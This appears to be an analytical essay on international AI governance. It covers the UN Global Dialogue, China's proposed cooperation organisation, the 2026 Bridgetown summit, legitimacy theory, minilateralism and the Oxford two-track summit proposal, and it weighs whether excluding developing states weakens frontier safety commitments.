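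2. Lasting gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can develop and govern AI.
3. Governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a suitable place to bring existing efforts together.

The first two points follow developing countries' priorities closely. The text on capacity goes further than most summit texts because it covers the ability to govern AI as well as to use it. But none of the four areas concerns frontier models, although safety was one of the dialogue's four themes and most non-government groups had ranked it first.

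Some participants had asked for much more. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* asked the co-chairs to include "red lines", or prohibitions. One of these, on AI that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats worse, does not appear among the four areas of agreement. It may have had too little support, or the co-chairs may have thought prohibitions went beyond what a discussion forum could report.

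Disagreements between governments are also easier to see in the statements from Geneva than in a list of agreements. The American official, Katie Strickland, emphasised adoption and economic growth, while the European Commission's Roberto Viola warned against a race to the bottom and asked for a credible scientific baseline. Tanner and colleagues report that, at a discussion two weeks later, several experts saw the meeting as a real opening for governments of the Global South, while others found it abstract, with no clear next step.

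### The Chinese route

In Shanghai in July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea at an Asia-Pacific summit that autumn. A year after Li's proposal, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the organisation. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

The timing helped China. On 17 June 2026, as G7 leaders were finishing their summit at Evian, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join. American officials had just been discussing which "trusted partners" could use the most advanced American models. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) contrasted that plan with China's offer of cheap or free models and concluded that two separate systems were forming. The Chinese offer is attractive to a government with little money and no special relationship with Washington.

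#### What it offers on safety

Chinese officials have described the organisation mainly as a platform for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation, with less emphasis on safety. Safety is more prominent in related Chinese projects. At the July 2026 conference, China's planning agency published an action plan for AI cooperation that lists "security governance" among its eight areas. Earlier that month, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating models. Either project could become part of the new organisation's work, but that would not commit its members to testing frontier models or stopping at a given level of risk.

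#### Who holds the pen

The questions about the G7's drafting power apply here too, because China set the agenda, as Japan did for the Hiroshima code. But any country can join, whereas the G7 limited the drafting to eight delegations and invited others to support the result afterwards.

The important question is what the 29 signatories could change before they signed. Tanner and colleagues report the number of signatories but do not say who drafted the agreement. Chinese officials most likely wrote the first draft, since China proposed the organisation, promoted it and hosted the signing. The other signatories could still have negotiated changes, as a year is long enough for serious negotiation. But there is no leaked draft to compare with the final version, so there is even less evidence of their influence than there was at Bletchley.

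The number of countries doesn't settle the question either, since twenty-nine is about 15 per cent of the UN's membership, almost the same number as at Bletchley and less than half the number in the G7's Hiroshima Friends Group. But an organisation could give its members a formal vote on later decisions, which the Friends Group does not. Developing countries could eventually write its safety standards if members have equal votes, but they would be in much the same position as the Friends Group's members if China has a veto or controls the budget.

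Some countries are using both routes. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that Pakistan welcomed the UN dialogue and backed the Chinese initiative. Using both makes sense for a government worried about gatekeeping, since it avoids relying on one gatekeeper. Joining the Chinese organisation is therefore weak evidence that a country prefers China's views on AI risk.

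### The call from Bridgetown

The most important attempt so far to connect small states' demands with frontier safety was a special summit on AI safety that Mottley and Guterres co-hosted in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026. More than 250 people from governments, companies, research bodies and campaign groups took part, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a Chinese-language news report. The UN had planned to leave military uses of AI out of the discussions, but Guterres repeated his support for banning autonomous weapons, as allAfrica reports.

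#### What Guterres asked for

At the end of the summit Guterres called on UN members to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. The UN's account lists six elements:

- shared safety measures;
- common approaches to testing;
- clear safeguards and standards;
- basic requirements for transparency;
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
- support so that every country can put these into practice.

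He urged governments to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That is much more ambitious than beginning discussions, but the framework would be voluntary. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", Gill had told reporters three days earlier, and he expected countries to use it as a basis for their national systems.

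The next day, at the Security Council, Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify their risks. He wanted AI companies to be accountable the way makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants are, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Those industries have licences and inspectors with legal powers, which a voluntary framework would not provide.

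#### What Barbados added

Mottley mainly argued that safety and inclusion depend on each other. She said that a country that cannot understand or regulate an AI system cannot protect its people from it. This counters the claim that developing countries must choose between capacity and safety, and the last of Guterres's six elements reflects her argument. But Barbados was not the only source of the idea, because Finland and Norway had already called in September for evaluation capacity in all regions.

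Mottley's proposal for a kill switch was newer. She wanted a buyer's right to cut off a model to be "a condition of the sale". The Paris Call, which developers had signed two weeks earlier, includes a commitment to build shutdown mechanisms, but it leaves developers in control of them, while Mottley wanted the customer's government to have that power. This would give a small state real protection if a model started attacking its banks, although switching off local access would not stop an agent running on servers abroad. Her proposal is not among the framework's six elements.

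The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Mottley said participants had pressed for support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give each country a basic level of computing power. The UN had not planned to negotiate an outcome, so these requests do not commit the governments that attended.

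Bridgetown is therefore the strongest case of a state outside the usual drafting group influencing language on frontier risk. The influence was mostly on the setting and the link with capacity. The appeals that European leaders launched in September and early November had already included independent evaluation and common testing.

#### How others responded

The responses were friendly, but the respondents wanted different things. In a video message, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, promoted his own Paris Call, which he said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles before selling in a market. Mottley's "condition of the sale" rests on the same idea, but Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, while France can threaten to close the EU's market. Small states would probably need to act together, or sign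 up to a larger market's rules, before a developer changed its terms for them.

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, accepted that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but he also wanted it to spread faster in the Global South. According to Telecompaper, Finland's government took the main message to be that AI should be human-centric and well governed, with its benefits shared more evenly. By then, 32 countries and the European Commission had signed Finland's joint appeal with Norway, which 22 leaders had supported at launch.

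The United States is the largest obstacle. Before the summit, the UN expected Chinese experts and a senior American diplomat to attend, which suggests some American interest. But in September 2025 the American government had opposed any centralised international authority over AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. A year later, at the Security Council, it again rejected international controls while China called for shared governance, as The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports. A voluntary framework would not be such an authority, but American officials might still object to "independent oversight" because most of the models an overseer would examine are American.

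The timetable is also awkward. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet a deadline that Guterres set. The obvious place to negotiate is the second Global Dialogue, which Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. But it lasts only two days, the first session did not negotiate a text, and the General Assembly has not mandated any sessions after the second.

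## Does leaving states out make a safety commitment less legitimate?

Excluding states from the AI summits weakens any claim that the summit texts should become rules for everyone, but it matters much less for promises that governments make about their own conduct. Mia Mottley asked the UN for rules that every state had been able to shape. Like many critics of the summits, she assumed that an agreement has less authority if most countries had no part in it, which is partly right. There is little evidence so far that excluded states have resisted the texts.

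### The right to make rules, and the belief in that right

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has that right. A summit could be popular because its host invited everybody and still have no good claim to set rules for AI developers. Surveys can measure whether people believe an institution has the right to rule, but not whether that belief is correct.

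Buchanan and Keohane use "ruling" to mean issuing rules and attaching penalties to breaking them or rewards to following them. They had in mind bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the UN Security Council. The summit declarations carry neither penalties nor rewards, so on a strict reading the governments that signed them are not ruling anybody, and outsiders have no rule to object to. This is the simplest reply to complaints about exclusion, and it is sufficient if nobody uses the text again.

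Governments reuse voluntary commitments when they write laws. Wording from the White House pledges of 2023 ended up in the recitals of the EU's AI Act, and the law now requires some developers to have the kind of safety framework that companies promised at Seoul. An Indian company that wants European customers may one day have to follow rules that began as a voluntary understanding between a few rich governments and mostly American companies.

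### Why consent is not enough

The usual test of legitimacy in diplomacy is consent, meaning that rules bind the states that agreed to them. Buchanan and Keohane reject this test. Many governments are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens, so their consent can't make a rule legitimate, and requiring every state to agree would give tyrannies a veto. A weak state's consent may also be hardly voluntary, since refusing to join the WTO, for example, would seriously harm its economy.

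Buchanan and Keohane give more weight to democratic states that respect rights, and presume that an institution is illegitimate without those states' continuing consent. In their view, this consent is not enough, because democratic governments answer to their own voters and tend to ignore foreigners. Since democracies are on average richer, a group of them may serve their own voters in ways that harm the world's poorest people. Buchanan and Keohane wrote long before the AI summits, but their argument is close to the main objection to the leaders' group at Seoul, which consisted of ten high-income countries and the EU.

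Their own standard has three parts:

- Democratic states continue to consent to the institution.
- The institution does not persist in violating basic human rights, brings benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly better, and broadly lives up to its own goals and procedures.
- Outsiders can get enough information to judge all this, and to challenge the institution's goals and the way it answers for its conduct.

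The last part matters most for excluded states. Buchanan and Keohane say in a note that legitimacy requires campaigners, researchers and other outsiders to be able to find out what an institution is doing and argue with it, but does not at present require everyone affected to take part in evaluating it. They compare a secretive institution to a used-car dealer who won't let a mechanic look under the bonnet, because people may reasonably assume the worst of both. By this standard, not publishing the summits' drafts is a more serious fault than inviting so few states.

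Openness can make talks fail, because negotiators who bargain in public tend to take aggressive positions for show. A summit host could avoid most of this problem by negotiating in private and then publishing which proposals it rejected and why.

### Participation, procedure and results

Political scientists who study the EU use a different set of tests. Fritz Scharpf divided democratic legitimacy into input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation in decisions, and output legitimacy, which comes from decisions that solve their problems. When people disagree, participation can support a decision through either the widest possible agreement among those affected or the preference of a majority, according to Scharpf's *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998).

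Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added "throughput", the quality of the procedure that turns demands into policies. She judges it by whether the process is effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation. Wide participation and good results can each partly make up for a lack of the other. According to Schmidt, a good procedure does not make up for thin participation or poor results, but an incompetent or biased one damages public trust however good the results are.

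Scharpf and Schmidt developed these tests for a union with a fixed membership, so they could take for granted who "the people" were. The AI summits have no fixed membership, so whether a commitment passes the tests often depends on which people one counts.

### The Seoul leaders' declaration

The declaration of 21 May 2024 is a useful test case because it had the fewest signatories of any summit declaration.

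The Seoul Declaration passes the participation test if it concerns only its signatories, since all of them agreed to it and their governments had won elections. If it concerns everyone whom a dangerous model could hurt, it fails both of Scharpf's versions of the test, because the ten countries that signed have only 11 per cent of the world's people. But the declaration's full title promises "safe, innovative and inclusive AI".

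The procedure was poor even for participants, since EU governments had to rush through the drafts. Outsiders saw no drafts. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) finds similar faults across the summit series. The summits have no secretariat, no transparent way of choosing hosts, and no system for checking whether anyone has kept the promises made at the previous summit.

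The results were better, though modest. The network of AI safety institutes that the leaders proposed was set up and included Kenya, so at least one outsider benefited directly. The leaders achieved less on the companies' promises, which they only "noted" and which many of the companies were slow to keep.

The three tests therefore lead to different conclusions. Participation gives a German, but not a Nigerian, a reason to accept the declaration. Both could give it some credit for the network, but neither has much reason to trust the procedure. If Schmidt is right that bad procedure casts doubt on everything else, the procedural failure is the most damaging of the three results, and it would have been the easiest to fix.

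The group's small size is also hard to defend as necessary for getting results. A day later, the much larger group of ministers agreed a statement that went further on dangerous capabilities and risk thresholds. By Buchanan and Keohane's test of comparative benefit, this counts against the leaders' text, because a broader and more ambitious alternative existed. In the text's defence, the leaders' network does exist, while governments never agreed the thresholds.

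### Should everyone affected have a say?

In *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, an essay that GovAI published shortly before the Bletchley summit, Adan argues for inclusion on moral grounds. Companies release AI products in one country, but the effects are global. If a system can spread misinformation, for example, someone can use it for that purpose anywhere. Adan concludes that the affected countries should have a say in designing the rules.

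Being affected by a decision cannot by itself entitle a state to a say in it. Decisions by the American central bank affect borrowers in Rwanda, but hardly anyone thinks Rwanda should have a vote on them. The case for a say is stronger with frontier AI because the possible harm is extreme and states cannot opt out of it. A government that refuses to buy a chatbot for its schools is still exposed to a pandemic that somebody starts with a model's help. The argument therefore applies more strongly to catastrophic risk than to most other AI policy, yet developing countries have had the least influence on catastrophic risk.

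#### Do absent states benefit anyway?

Preventing such a catastrophe would help everyone, including people whose governments took no part in the negotiations. If American and British testers stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent, people in Malawi are safer too, even though their government paid nothing for the testing. This is a good reason for absent states not to obstruct testing.

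However, it does not give the testers authority over them. Buchanan and Keohane point out that an institution can serve people's interests without having the right to rule them. They also mention the complaint that rich countries take an unfair share of the benefits even when everybody gains. Safety measures can burden some countries much more than others. When the American government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models in June 2026, organisations abroad lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software. A country without its own developers suffers that kind of loss whether or not the restriction makes the world safer.

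The argument also depends on results. Nobody can show that the declarations of 2023 and 2024 have prevented a catastrophe, so for now absent states have received only a few shared tests and a promise.

#### Do governments speak for their people?

Including a government in negotiations does not guarantee that its citizens are represented. An authoritarian state's signature increases the number of participating countries but is not evidence of what its people want. Even in a democracy, voters have very little influence over the officials who draft the text.

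A developing-country host also doesn't guarantee that ordinary people or campaigners are heard. Hickok and colleagues credit India with giving civil society groups more space at the New Delhi summit than earlier hosts had, but found that the groups' discussions had little connection with the decisions. The organisers did not let civil society in at all on the day of the prime minister's speech. Governments and campaigners may also want different things, as they did in the UN's consultation before its Geneva dialogue.

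Some governments do not represent their people, so a long list of signatories does not prove popular support. But this is a poor reason to exclude states, because people with an unrepresentative government gain nothing when that government is also kept out. The same objection applies to the states that take part in the negotiations.

Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review essay on global AI governance, notes that a small number of private companies decide which frontier models to build, with what safeguards, and when to release them. Including more states in the drafting group might therefore give them more influence over the text but none over the models. Chesterman adds that states still have great power over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves. But this power is very uneven. The United States can order a model offline and the EU can fine its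 developer, while most excluded states could do little more than block the product at home.

### Could frontier development move to states outside the agreement?

The practical argument for inclusion is that rules fail if companies can escape them by moving an activity to wherever the rules are weakest, which lawyers call regulatory arbitrage. In *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, a report published by the youth organisation Encode before the Paris summit, Podar, Baffour and colleagues compare AI to toxic waste. In the 1980s and 1990s, companies in rich countries shipped their waste to poor countries with weak environmental laws, until governments agreed the Basel Convention to control the trade.

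The comparison with waste exports shows that arbitrage happens, but not that it would happen in frontier AI. Frontier development is harder to move than waste, which needs only a ship and a willing port, because it requires a huge supply of chips and electricity, along with specialist staff.

*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues in more detail that countries such as India and Singapore could substantially affect catastrophic risk. It describes several ways dangerous development might take place there, each of which needs a separate answer.

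#### National supercomputers

A government could build its own supercomputers. Abungu and colleagues cite India's AIRAWAT supercomputer, which ranked 75th in the world in 2023, and the country's plans for larger ones. They thought it fairly likely that some Global South countries would be able to train highly capable AI, especially if leaders came to see a domestic model as essential to development.

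That now looks optimistic for most of them. According to the UN scientific panel's figures, the United States and China have about nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and everyone else, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf states, shares the rest. Cheaper training methods could change this, but today any other country would find it very hard to host frontier AI development.

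#### Data centres abroad

A company could instead stay where it is and rent computers elsewhere. Abungu and colleagues explain why distance need not prevent this. Running a model for customers involves constantly exchanging data with them, so it helps to be nearby, but training a model doesn't require those exchanges. Data centres large enough for training were also spreading. In 2023, training the most capable models was thought to need at least around 10 megawatts, and Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than 1,000 megawatts in India over ten years.

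They concede that companies had so far preferred to train close to home (OpenAI trained GPT-4 in Iowa) and that American regulation would probably remain the main control, since the leading companies have their headquarters in the United States. A company that moved its computers abroad would still have to obey American orders like the one that took Anthropic's best models offline. To escape American control, a developer would have to move its management and much of its staff, and still find someone to sell it chips.

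A company has no reason to move to a state outside an agreement to escape a voluntary promise, because it can change the promise instead. When Anthropic no longer wanted to promise a pause, it rewrote its policy. Regulatory arbitrage is therefore a reason to worry about future binding rules, but a weak criticism of the present texts.

#### China

Chinese companies already develop frontier AI, and their government signed neither of the texts that governments agreed at Seoul. China's absence is the clearest example of a missing state making a safety commitment less effective. This is a reason to include China, but it gives a host no particular reason to invite Bolivia or Chad, which would have to rely on the moral case for inclusion.

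#### Open models and cheaper tools

Including more states matters more if dangerous capabilities spread. Adan expects them to spread as training becomes cheaper and knowledge travels, and notes that for some dangers, one careless state is enough to cause harm elsewhere. Her example is software for designing biological molecules, which needs relatively little computing power and could help someone make a weapon. If one country allows the software to be published, every other country is exposed.

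Abungu and colleagues describe a similar problem with open models. Developers can fine-tune such a model (train it further for a new purpose) for a small fraction of what it cost to build, and they may make it more dangerous in the process. The Paris Call shows that some developers accept at least part of this argument.

This is the most convincing practical reason for a broad agreement, but it also shows why an invitation is not enough. Abungu and colleagues want governments to require developers who fine-tune the most advanced models to assess and report the risks. They admit that the well-resourced agencies this requires have "never been a strong suit" of most Global South countries. A state that signs but cannot enforce the agreement leaves nearly as large a gap as one that never signed, so developing countries' requests for training and money are, on this point, requests for safety measures.

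#### Workers who train the models

Some developing countries already have a small part in frontier development. Companies improve their models by paying people, many of them in poorer countries, to compare answers and mark the better one. Abungu and colleagues cite Sama, an American contractor for OpenAI that reportedly paid workers in Kenya about 13 to 16 dollars a day to label data. They suggest that governments could raise wages or taxes in this industry, which would make highly capable AI more expensive to build.

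Raising wages for human feedback work might not restrain large AI companies, which could probably afford it. It could also backfire. Human feedback helps teach models to refuse harmful requests, so a company facing a higher price might buy less safety training and release the model anyway. Higher wages are easy to defend for the workers' sake, but they are a clumsy way to control catastrophic risk.

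### What do people think of international bodies?

Legitimacy in the sociological sense depends on people's beliefs, so judging whether exclusion damages it requires evidence about those beliefs. Opinion polls give a rough idea. During the euro crisis, average trust in the EU fell from 57 per cent in September 2007 to 33 per cent at the end of 2012, according to Scharpf's *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* (2014). A fall like this cannot show how much was due to procedure, because people were also unhappy with the results and the economy was in trouble for other reasons while EU institutions were taking decisions in new ways.

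Survey experiments are better at separating causes, because researchers describe the same organisation differently to randomly chosen groups and compare the groups' confidence in it. *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (2019), by Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg, reports an experiment of this kind in four countries in different parts of the world. An organisation's procedures and its performance both affected people's confidence in it. A wider range of qualities mattered for economic organisations than for those dealing with security or, especially, climate change.

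Frontier safety has more in common with security and climate than with trade, so the public may be less demanding about how governments negotiate it. This is a guess, because the experiment was not about AI. It also concerned permanent organisations, and very few people have heard of the Seoul declaration. Ministers and officials mostly decide whether a state joins a summit text, and they may react to exclusion quite differently from the public.

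Abungu and colleagues think many citizens of rich countries, particularly countries with large immigrant communities, would also dislike their governments shutting out places where so many people will live with the effects of AI. An experiment could test this by telling some respondents that developing countries had helped write an AI agreement and others that they had not.

The EU's experience suggests that leaving states out may become a bigger problem as commitments become stricter. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, argued that weak participation caused the EU little trouble as long as its policies rested on broad agreement between governments, but that difficulties arise when a problem needs common action and governments cannot agree. The AI summits have mostly avoided such disagreement by asking for little. A binding limit on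 frontier models would be much more controversial, and governments would have to explain who gave them the right to set it.

### Have excluded states resisted later rules?

Adan warned in 2023 that states left out at the beginning would be less committed later, and Abungu and colleagues expected "deep suspicion" and weak support. Both predictions are reasonable, but some of the precedents behind them are poor comparisons.

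Adan suggests that mistrust among sidelined countries contributed to the failure of the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, two treaties that mainly rich countries negotiated among themselves. But the decisive opposition came from within the negotiating group. France withdrew from the investment talks in 1998, after a leaked draft had caused an outcry among campaigners, and the European Parliament rejected the anti-counterfeiting treaty in 2012 after street protests in Europe. Secrecy was a major complaint in both cases, so they support Schmidt's point about bad procedure better than the claim that excluded states retaliate.

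Podar and colleagues use the UN's 2018 migration compact to show that agreements need support from a wide range of countries. But the compact shows that including countries in negotiations does not guarantee their agreement, since every UN member could take part and governments including the United States, Australia and Hungary still pulled out.

A better precedent, described by Abungu and colleagues, is the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. It required all members to protect patents, including those on medicines, for at least 20 years. Developing countries formally agreed to this in the 1986–1994 trade talks, but according to research cited by Buchanan and Keohane, their consent to the new trade rules was merely nominal because the alternatives were so bad. During the HIV/AIDS epidemic, South Africa and other African countries argued that public health should come before patents.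 In 2001 WTO members confirmed that governments could license other companies to make a patented drug without the patent owner's consent, and in 2003 they allowed countries without drug factories to import drugs made under these licenses.

Developing countries spent years getting WTO rules reinterpreted, rather than leaving the organization or openly defying it. They might well respond the same way to binding AI rules that ignored their interests, which would be a real drawback even if the rules survived. Governments that dislike the present, non-binding texts have an easier option, which is to do nothing.

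#### The record on AI

Many governments have endorsed texts they did not help draft, as the growth of the Hiroshima Friends Group shows. But endorsement requires little of them, so it is weak evidence that they regard the texts as legitimate.

Adan's prediction about rival coalitions has been more accurate. She expected China to try to fill any gap Western countries left, and China has since founded its World AI Cooperation Organization. The timing fits, but China's cheap models would attract poor countries regardless of how Britain or France ran their summits.

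No government that publicly explained its refusal to sign a frontier safety text gave exclusion from the drafting as the reason. The best-known refusals came from the United States and the United Kingdom in Paris, and both objected to the content. India and China did not join the Paris Call and gave no public explanation.

This is not strong evidence that exclusion is harmless. Hosts did not ask most of the excluded states to sign, so those states had nothing to refuse. Officials who feel slighted may also stay quiet, especially if they hope to be invited next time.

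States can resent being left out without resisting safety rules. Mottley has complained about exclusion more openly than most leaders, yet the kill switch she proposed would control frontier developers more tightly than anything in the summit declarations.

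## Would a small group of states do better than a universal forum?

The usual argument for leaving states out, that small groups get more done, is partly right for frontier AI because a few governments have authority over the main developers. But outsiders tend to adopt a small group's rules only when they gain something by it or lose something by refusing, as the histories of bank regulation and the ozone treaty show. The AI summit texts have offered very few incentives of either kind.

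### The argument for small groups

Scholars call this approach "minilateralism". In his 2009 *Foreign Policy* essay *Minilateralism*, Moisés Naím urged governments to stop seeking agreement among nearly 200 countries and instead find a "magic number" for each problem, the fewest countries that could make the largest difference. He put the number at about 20 for climate change, because the top 20 polluters produced 75 per cent of greenhouse gases.

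By the same reasoning, the magic number for frontier AI is about two, because the United States and China have most of the computing power. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the EU's share at only about 5 per cent.

In a small group, fewer states can veto an agreement. Falkner (2015), in *A minilateral solution for global climate change?*, explains that each additional government brings interests the others must accommodate and side deals they must strike. At the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, two weeks of talks among all countries failed to produce a treaty, but a small group including the United States, China and India agreed a short accord at the end.

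Small groups can also draw on more expertise. Few governments employ people who can test a frontier model, and Velasco and colleagues note that the early AI summits benefited from hosts who knew the subject, which later hosts may not. An even stronger argument is that a small group can consist of the states with control over frontier developers. The American government needed only one order to take Anthropic's best models off the market in June 2026. A declaration by 150 governments with no frontier developers would not have done that.

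### When the important governments disagree

Negotiating with fewer governments does not change what those governments want. Falkner points out that the Copenhagen accord succeeded because it avoided the hardest question, which was how to divide the burden of cutting emissions. A club that included all the big polluters would face the same obstacles as the UN, while one without the reluctant ones would cut emissions less. Trade talks among small groups of countries worked better after 1945 because each member gained from lower tariffs. Limits on frontier models look more like emissions cuts, since the United States and China would have to give up something that each wants to have before the other.

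The United States and China have recently tested the smallest possible group. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks by November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). They announced the talks under different names, with the White House using "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing "AI Dialogue", according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

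Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side explained how this would work. An incident channel between the two countries could still be more useful than most declarations, because they have nearly all the most powerful models. But two governments with nine-tenths of the computing power have published no threshold or testing requirement, so the number of countries negotiating was evidently not the main obstacle.

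Other small groups avoid the disagreement by leaving one side out. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). European-led groups have the reverse problem if the United States stays out, because a G7 text on frontier AI would then cover very few of the chips used to train it. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that in October 2025 the other six G7 members had AI computing power equal to 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 231,000 for China and 1,079,000 for the United States.

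### When a group serves itself

A group that chooses its own members can also agree to do little. Falkner's example is the Asia-Pacific Partnership, which the Bush administration started as an alternative to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. It was the right size and included some large polluters, but several governments in it doubted the need for urgent action. It closed after five years with little visible effect on emissions.

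Naím expected outsiders to call small groups undemocratic. He answered that any country could join later if it accepted the original members' rules. Countries that joined later would therefore be following rules they hadn't helped write. *Debating "Minilateralism"* (2009), a reply on the international law blog Opinio Juris, criticized the debate for all but ignoring such questions of norms and legality.

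The same dispute has returned with AI. The Toda Peace Institute criticised the kind of coalition of democracies that Dario Amodei promoted at Evian, arguing that a biological weapon designed with a model's help would threaten people regardless of their government's alliances. This is a good argument for rules that apply worldwide, but it doesn't follow that every country must help write them.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a joint American-led project to build frontier models. It predicts that such a project would face fewer doubts about its legitimacy than one country or company acting alone, provided that several democratic governments control it. That is probably right, but the comparison is only with the worst alternatives.

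Whose interests a group serves depends more on its members than on its size. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) scores AI bodies on several scales. For emphasis on development, it gives the Bletchley summit zero out of two and the UN's dialogue and scientific panel two. But BRICS, which the paper also classes as a club, scores two as well, so a small group that includes developing countries can emphasize development.

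Small groups also multiply. The Geneva Graduate Institute identified four competing approaches on offer in July 2026: the UN dialogue, China's new organisation, the American-led Pax Silica alliance, and a plan by Demis Hassabis for an industry-funded American body to vet frontier models. Each may be efficient for its members, but a government outside the last three has to work out which rules its companies will end up following.

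Universal forums also have limits. The UN's Geneva dialogue led to a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues". *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (Chatham House, 2026) doubted that this could offset a technological imbalance that leaves many countries dependent on American or Chinese systems. A large event does not give everyone influence either. Alanoca and Okolo (2026) report that the New Delhi summit recorded 600,000 participants but still drew criticism for corporate capture and for physically excluding civil society.

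### The Oxford Martin two-track proposal

In an Oxford memo published on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues proposed continuing the summits in two tracks with different members, to try to get the advantages of both kinds of forum.

Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI, including risks that cross borders and ways to bring national regulation closer together. Governments would qualify by criteria such as:

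- national AI capability;
- legal authority over companies that build the most advanced systems;
- a concentration of expert talent;
- existing or planned AI regulation.

The memo names the EU and 15 countries as possible members: Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. They include all ten countries from the Seoul leaders' meeting. China and India are the only developing countries on the list, which has no African or Latin American countries. The 15 countries have a little under half of the world's population, about three-quarters of it in India and China.

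Track 2 would cover the use of AI in the public interest and its wider effects on society. It would be much broader than Track 1 but not open like a UN meeting, because the host or a steering committee of Track 1 members would propose whom to invite.

The steering committee's members would also set the Track 1 agenda through a multi-year plan, while each summit's host would set the Track 2 agenda. Track 1 countries would choose the hosts two years ahead, and only they could bid to host. Past, present and future hosts would work together, with a small permanent staff. The memo advises governments to concentrate their political effort on Track 1 if they sign declarations.

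Leading AI companies would also take part in Track 1, as observers if only states could be members. Their participation would make promises easier to carry out. Two of the memo's authors worked for Google DeepMind, an obvious candidate for a place. Another, Henry de Zoete, had helped lead Britain's negotiations for Seoul. Others included researchers at Chinese institutions and Adan, who had argued before Bletchley for including the Global South. The memo says its authors do not all agree with every recommendation.

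#### The update of July 2026

In *One Year Later*, published on 15 July 2026, Velasco and colleagues kept the two tracks. By then the UN had its own dialogue on AI, and the summits had grown much larger and had hosts lined up until 2028. But the summits still relied on informal arrangements, and each host chose the agenda and improvised a staff.

The update mainly shifts the emphasis from designing the series to making it last. The first memo, in 2025, suggested a light secretariat that could grow. The update calls for a "more durable" one, along with coordinated agendas and separate technical meetings, so that larger public events do not crowd out work on frontier AI. That was a fair worry after New Delhi, where governments agreed a declaration that did not mention frontier AI. None of the first memo's five contributors from Chinese organisations is among the update's 14 authors. Their absence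 may have no political meaning, but the plan depends on Beijing's consent and would look stronger with them involved.

#### Objections to the two tracks

The paper concedes that a select group would lose some perceived legitimacy, that "AI-leading" is hard to define, and that a few powerful countries might dominate. It defends the idea on the grounds that poorer countries already have a place in global institutions that deal with AI more broadly.

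That defence assigns risks and benefits to separate forums. At the UN in Geneva, Costa Rica argued that whoever runs the tests decides which risks count, and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, has since asked for the power to cut off a dangerous model. Neither country could raise these concerns in Track 1, although Google might be an observer there.

The criteria are also looser than they look. Spain and Italy are on the list, presumably because of their talent and regulation, although neither is home to a leading frontier developer. Brazil could make a similar case. Kenya was a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes, which at least shows an interest in testing.

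The proposed hosting rule is also flawed because it would leave Africa and Latin America with no country able to bid. Summits would rotate among regions, with the Track 1 countries in each region bidding for its turn, and those two regions would have no Track 1 countries. The criteria would be open to periodic review, so this could change, but the existing members would carry out the review.

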